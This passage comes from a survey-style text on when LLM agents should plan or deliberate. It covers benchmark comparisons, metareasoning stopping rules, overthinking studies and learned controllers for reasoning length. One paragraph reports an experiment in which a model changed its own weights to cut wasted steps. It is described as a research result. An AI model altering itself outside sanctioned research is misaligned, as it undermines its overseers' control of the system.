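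Testing planning only on failed tasks also hides any harm it does, since results cannot get worse on tasks that agents always fail. Zambrano and colleagues checked the 14 tasks that every model had always solved, and the planning agents solved nearly all of them. They did not test planning on the 209 tasks with mixed results, where it could have helped or hurt.

### Whether stronger models benefit less

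A strong model may need a written plan less, but it should also write better plans. Experiments that vary the model give conflicting results on which effect is larger.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested planning with the rest of the agent unchanged. With planning on, the agent had to write a plan before its first action, could update it during the task, and saw the current version before every step. These are the results for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified:

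| Model | Resolved without plan | Resolved with plan | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 |

Planning significantly changed only the weakest model's resolve rate. Without a plan, that model often stopped after a few steps, and 68.6% of its runs ended before it had edited a file, compared with 27.8% with a plan. The plan may have worked mainly as a reminder to keep going, and a plain instruction not to stop early might have done the same job more cheaply. For the two strongest models, planning cut costs by about 30% because they spent less time checking their work after editing. They scored slightly lower with a plan, but the difference could be due to chance.

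Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found the opposite pattern. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace had registered the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to how researchers set up the agent. Five models tried each question three times with each of three set-ups. The first was ReAct. In the second, the model wrote a plan without access to tools and then carried it out. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a "rater" that reviewed progress during the task. On the 86 harder questions, the scores were:

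| Model | ReAct | Plan, then execute | Plan, execute and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 24.5% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 86.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 82.2% | 77.9% |

Opus did better with a plan, but the weaker Haiku did worse. The size of the gains from planning is doubtful because, unlike the planning agents, the ReAct agent had a web browser instead of a search tool and lacked a text editor. The table also leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service, which mostly affected the two planning set-ups. If those attempts count as wrong answers, Opus scores 65.5% with a plan instead of 82.4%. The planning agents averaged 6.4 tool calls per attempt, compared with 22.0 for ReAct, so more tool use doesn't explain their gains.

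The last two columns are a fairer comparison because both set-ups had the same tools. Adding a reviewer raised Haiku's score by 26 points, lowered Gemini's by 11, and made no clear difference for the other three models. Haiku planned worst of the five, and review during the task seems to have made up for that.

The quality of the plan also mattered in experiments that let one model write code from another's plan. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 14 models on two sets of programming problems, with and without a plan of their own. The plan raised the score in only 11 of the 28 comparisons. A plan by GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest model in the study, usually helped the others a great deal. These are some of the results on the 175 problems from LiveCodeBench:

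| Model writing the code | No plan | Its own plan | GPT-5.6-Sol's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6% | 25.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4% | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7% | 50.7% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | 66.9% |

A plan for this kind of problem contains much of the solution, so the last column mostly measures the benefit of help from a better problem-solver. A plan from a worse one can lower the score. The newer Qwen3.8-27B fell from 58.3% to 50.9% when it worked from a plan by Qwen3.5-27B.

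*DCAS* (2026) reports a similar pattern on real software projects. The coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved 5.4 percentage points more of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with its own plan, 6.4 points more with a plan from a much larger Qwen model, and 15.0 points more with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Plans from Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model than Sonnet, led to slightly lower scores than Sonnet's plans did.

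A planning instruction can make a small model perform worse. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tried every combination of five components on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The instruction to divide the task into subgoals lowered the score on both sets of questions, averaged over all the ways of adding it to the other four components. The model could write only about 200 words per step, which left little room to plan and answer. The extra components hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5, whose scores stayed within a quarter of a point of one another.

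These results fit the idea that a model benefits from its own plan if it can write a good one but would not have followed the same approach without it. The smallest models often can't write a good plan, and the strongest may already follow the same approach without one. The form of the plan matters too. Nemotron-3 30B could revise its plan as it learned more, while Haiku had to write one before it could use any tools. This explanation comes after the fact, though, and it doesn't predict whether a particular model will benefit.

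The results for specifications are just as mixed. SpecFirst helped GPT-5.5 more than it helped the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, but WiseSpec's advantage on SWE-bench Pro shrank with the stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

A shrinking gain can also mean that the benchmark has become too easy. When Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 391 tasks from SWE-benchVerified, it passed 93% to 95% of them in three coding tools, so planning could add at most seven points. The share of failures that planning prevents would be a better measure for strong models, but measuring it reliably would require harder tasks or many more of them.

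Few tests cover the models of late 2026. In the most recent direct comparison, published by Wang and colleagues in November, GPT-5.6-Sol's own plan added about one point on LiveCodeBench and 4.3 points on the other set of problems. But the researchers had switched off its reasoning mode and told it to write only the finished plan, with no deliberation. People normally use such models with reasoning on, so the baseline would already do some planning before writing code. Newer models have appeared only in tests of related abilities. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was tested in SWE-Clar, but the researchers measured the benefit of asking questions only on two cheaper models.

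## Deciding how long to deliberate

An agent with a specification for the OpenRefine fix could keep reading files, asking for critiques and drafting plans indefinitely, but at some point it has to start editing. A rule for choosing that point comes from research on *bounded rationality*, the study of how to decide well with limited time and computing power.

### Comparing the next thought with its cost

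Russell and Wefald set out the rule in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Their agent always has a default action, which is the best one it has found so far. It can take that action now or compute further. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, give the net value of a further computation as:

Net value = value of the action chosen afterwards − value of the default action − cost of the delay

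The agent repeatedly carries out the computation with the highest expected net value. When no computation has a positive expected net value, the agent takes the default action.

Under this rule, thinking is worthwhile only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent would by default edit both branches of the OpenRefine importer. Opening the test file takes a minute and has a 30% chance of revealing a mistake that would take 20 minutes to undo. Checking the file therefore saves an average of six minutes, so the agent should do it. If a second look has only a 2% chance of changing the plan, it saves an average of 24 seconds but takes another minute, so the agent should start editing. The agent can value a question to the user in the same way.

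An agent can rarely do this calculation, because it would have to know in advance how likely further thought is to change its decision. Game-playing programs like those Russell and Wefald worked with can estimate that likelihood from statistics on past searches. A coding agent has no comparable statistics on rereading a particular bug report. The calculation also takes time that the agent could spend on the task.

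Russell and Wefald made the problem manageable by valuing each step of deliberation separately, as if the agent would act immediately afterward. This can make the agent stop deliberating too soon. If it must read two files before its plan would change, reading either one alone looks worthless.

A wrong specification also distorts the estimate. An agent that has never considered CSV users will see little chance that more reading could change its plan, so, following the rule, it will stop when it most needs to keep reading.

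### Simpler stopping rules

In practice, agents use simpler signals:

| Stop when | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A set number of rounds has passed | REAgent revises its requirements for up to four rounds | Easy and hard tasks have the same limit |
| The agent says it has finished | SpecFirst's spec agent decides when its document is complete | The agent may not know what it has missed |
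| A critic has no new objections | Qiu and Gill's reviewer and critic agree that nothing needs fixing | The critic may miss a fault or keep raising trivial ones |
| Several samples agree | The agent drafts plans until three match | The samples may share a misreading |
| The agent reaches a spending cap | SpecFirst allows 1,000 turns and six hours | A cap limits the cost but ignores the benefit |

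Agreement between copies of a model can be especially misleading. Suppose again that a model wrongly reads the OpenRefine report as covering all imports 60% of the time. Three independent copies would all misread it 22% of the time and all read it correctly 6% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong 77% of the time.

*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) stays closer to the original rule. A controller monitors a model's internal states during reasoning and learns when to stop it. The score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for each token. With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, another 5,000 tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by at least five percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone still has to choose the penalty, and training requires tasks whose answers a program can check.

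### What a better specification costs

Developers can at least use average costs to judge whether a stage of deliberation is worth paying for. With GPT-5.5, SpecFirst cost $3.31 more per task than direct execution and raised the share of tests passed by 6.1 percentage points, about $0.54 per point. On a task with 770 tests, the median, that means about 47 more tests passed, at seven cents each. This is cheap if a developer would otherwise have to fix the failures by hand.

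The same money could instead go towards a second independent attempt, which costs $2.54 without a specification stage. That attempt would be better value than SpecFirst only if it added more than 4.7 points.

How much a second attempt adds depends on how far apart the two programs score. If one passes 54% of the tests and the other 64%, the better one is five points above their average, or half the gap between them. To add more than 4.7 points, the gap would have to average more than 9.4 points if the system always picked the better program. If it picked correctly only three times in four, regardless of the size of the gap, the gap would have to average almost 19 points. Picking the better program would also cost money, and Chen and colleagues did not test a second attempt, so it is unclear which option is the better use of money.

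The $0.54 is also an average over the whole specification stage, whereas the rule concerns the next step. Early probes probably reveal more than late ones, so the first dollar may have been well worth spending even if the third was not. Stopping the spec agent at several budgets would show when further spending stops helping.

A specification can recover some of its cost by making the coding cheaper. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cutting specifications down to a bare user story raised the cost of coding by 29.7%, with no clear change in the share of tasks solved. At that rate, coding from a full specification costs 23% less than coding from the user story alone, so the specification pays for itself if writing it costs less than this saving. The estimate is rough, since the experiment used only five tasks and the increase ranged from 13% to 115%. With GPT-5.5, the coding stage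 in SpecFirst cost 6% more with a specification than without one.

### Thinking instead of looking

*MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as reasoning that continues after its benefit no longer covers its cost. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, use the word more narrowly, for an agent that relies on its own reasoning when it should be getting feedback from its environment. They looked for three signs of this in about 4,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by 19 models:

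- *Analysis paralysis:* the agent keeps planning and makes little progress.
- *Rogue actions:* it issues a chain of actions at once, without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- *Premature disengagement:* it stops because it predicts an outcome that it has not checked.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each attempt for overthinking from 0 to 10 without knowing whether the fix had worked. Each additional point was associated with a drop in the resolve rate of about 8 percentage points for reasoning models and 16 for the others. This correlation doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures. An agent that is already stuck may plan more because nothing else has worked, and the smaller, weaker models generally had higher scores.

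The study also does not show that agents should think less. OpenAI's o1 resolved 29.1% of tasks at high reasoning effort and 21.0% at low effort, and its average overthinking score was slightly lower at high effort (2.43 against 2.77). When the researchers let o1 call tools through its built-in interface, its resolve rate at high effort rose to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Some of its apparent overthinking may have been trouble with the format for acting.

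Cuadron and colleagues also compared longer thought with a second attempt, a comparison missing for SpecFirst. Running o1 over the benchmark cost $400 at low effort and $1,400 at high effort. Making two low-effort attempts and keeping the one with the lower overthinking score resolved 27.3% of tasks for $800. Compared with a single low-effort attempt, the second attempt added 6.3 percentage points at $63 per point, while high effort added 8.1 points at $123 per point. This shows that a second attempt can be better value than longer thought, although the figures are for a 2024 model and leave out the cost of scoring the attempts.

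*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more literal case of deliberation preventing action. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-27B on simulated household tasks, with up to 50 steps per task and 512 tokens per reply. In 46% of steps on the test tasks, the model reached the token limit before it named an action, which wasted the step. In one example, it generated questions about what the task meant until it reached the limit. The end of each unfinished reply then appeared in the next prompt as the agent's last action, which led to more unfinished replies. After six or more wasted steps in a row, the agent wasted the next one 80% of the time.

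The model then found and made a small change to its own weights that reduced this behavior. Wasted steps fell to 39.5%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. A higher token limit might also have helped, so the result is stronger evidence that overrunning a fixed limit is harmful than that long deliberation is.

### How often to reconsider a plan

The value of planning ahead also depends on how long the plan stays useful. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studied this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes that appear and disappear. A *bold* agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity.

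Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. The cautious agents did better once the world changed quickly, since they noticed when a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared. A code repository that nobody else is editing also changes slowly, which favours making a plan and keeping to it, although the agent may still learn something that overturns the plan.

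An agent can also wait for a surprise before it reconsiders its plan. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner replanned only when the partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533, while an agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned 1,490. However, *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) cites experiments by Goh and colleagues in which a trigger based on the current state beat fixed schedules in one domain but only matched them or did worse in others.

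In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) found a similar balance with language models. They add that frequent replanning can make an agent erratic, especially if its plans are poor, a drawback the 1991 rule does not list separately. In a game about finding a path through a partly hidden graph, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often.

The main test was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Llama 3.3 70B did best when it planned every four steps, but the gain over never planning was modest and took about 20 times as many tokens. Models told to plan "only when necessary" often planned either always or never.

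### Training agents to decide when to plan

Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to make the choice:

1. The 70B model played 1,024 games, planning at intervals of 2 to 12 steps. It used 16 different planning prompts for variety.
2. The 8B model learned to imitate these games, including the steps at which the larger model had simply acted.
3. It then played Crafter itself, and reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour that earned rewards.

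| Model and training | When it planned | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no training | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, reinforcement only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement only | When it chose | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, imitation and reinforcement | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
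| 8B, imitation and reinforcement | When it chose | 0.387 | 1,714 |

With both stages of training, the small model matched the large model's best result while writing 85% fewer tokens. Without the imitation stage, the freedom to plan made it worse. Early penalties for planning too often had led many agents to stop planning, so the researchers dropped those penalties. In a separate test, penalizing each planning token made plans shorter and rarer but hardly changed the score, possibly because the agents had learned to act well without writing so much down.

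The game paused while the agent planned, so delay carried no penalty. The researchers trained agents only on this one game. The agents also chose when to plan during a task, not how long to work on a specification before starting.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, measure the value of extra thought more directly. During training, they save the agent's exact state before an action and finish the task from there twice, once with a short reasoning allowance for that action and once with a long one. They then compare the quality of the final results and the total work each run needed. A small controller learns to predict both differences, and in use it chooses long reasoning if:

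Predicted gain in quality + weighted saving in later work − price of using up the budget ≥ 0

This is close to Russell and Wefald's rule, with an estimate learned from outcomes. The table compares the same agent with a short allowance, a long one and the controller's choice:

| Tasks | Always short | Always long | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory questions, key-value store | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
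| Memory questions, vector store | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory questions, running summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Customer service | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

The controller beat constant long reasoning on five of the six sets, but by only one task each in programming and customer service. Its savings are more convincing, with 50.6% fewer tokens used on programming and 31.2% fewer model requests on mathematics. When the researchers shuffled the training outcomes among states, programming success fell by 7.9 points, so the controller had learned something about when longer reasoning helps.

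Yan and colleagues also report that their agent beat other methods by 17 to 33 points on the memory questions. Most of that advantage comes from parts of the agent other than its choice of how long to deliberate, because it already beat those methods when it was always given a short allowance.

Some agents need to learn to keep working. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) adds an explicit step in which the agent decides what work is worth doing next. At the main budget settings, this step improved results in every matched comparison, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. Agents with this step also used more of their budget than ordinary agents did, which is relevant to SpecFirst, where the baseline agents stopped long before their limit.

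### Tasks that favour early deliberation

Several features of a task should make early deliberation more valuable, but researchers have tested only some of them by changing the feature and measuring the effect:

| Feature | Why it should favour early deliberation | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions are hard to undo | The agent cannot repair a mistake later | Not directly |
| Execution is expensive | A wrong start wastes more | Not directly, though fuller specifications cut coding costs on five tasks |
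| Observation is cheap | The agent can settle doubts before it acts | Not directly, though probing was part of SpecFirst's gain |
| The environment changes slowly | The plan stays useful for longer | Yes, in Tileworld |
| There is time before a deadline | A better answer still arrives in time | Yes, in simulated laboratory decisions |

The laboratory decisions come from *Late but Valuable* (2026), which varied the deadline from 2.1 to 60 seconds. In one case, a model rejected a sample in its fast mode but accepted it after some thought. With a 2.1-second deadline, the second answer came too late, and the system rejected the sample by default. Multiplying the average value of an answer by the share that arrive on time can misjudge the benefit of thinking, because the cases where thought helps most may also take the longest and miss the deadline.

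The closest evidence on irreversible actions comes from the planning study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, in which one impossible action ended an attempt. Their acting agents had enough calls to read the task, check the state before every step of a shortest plan and submit the result, yet impossible actions still ended most of the failed attempts. The researchers didn't repeat the tasks with mistakes allowed, so it is unclear from this study whether deliberation helps more when errors can't be undone. Running the same tasks with and without an undo command would test this.

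If the agent can try its edit in a throwaway copy and easily see the result, that can also be a reason to begin sooner. If it had to run the fixed OpenRefine importer over a live database with no backup, another hour spent checking the specification could well be worthwhile.
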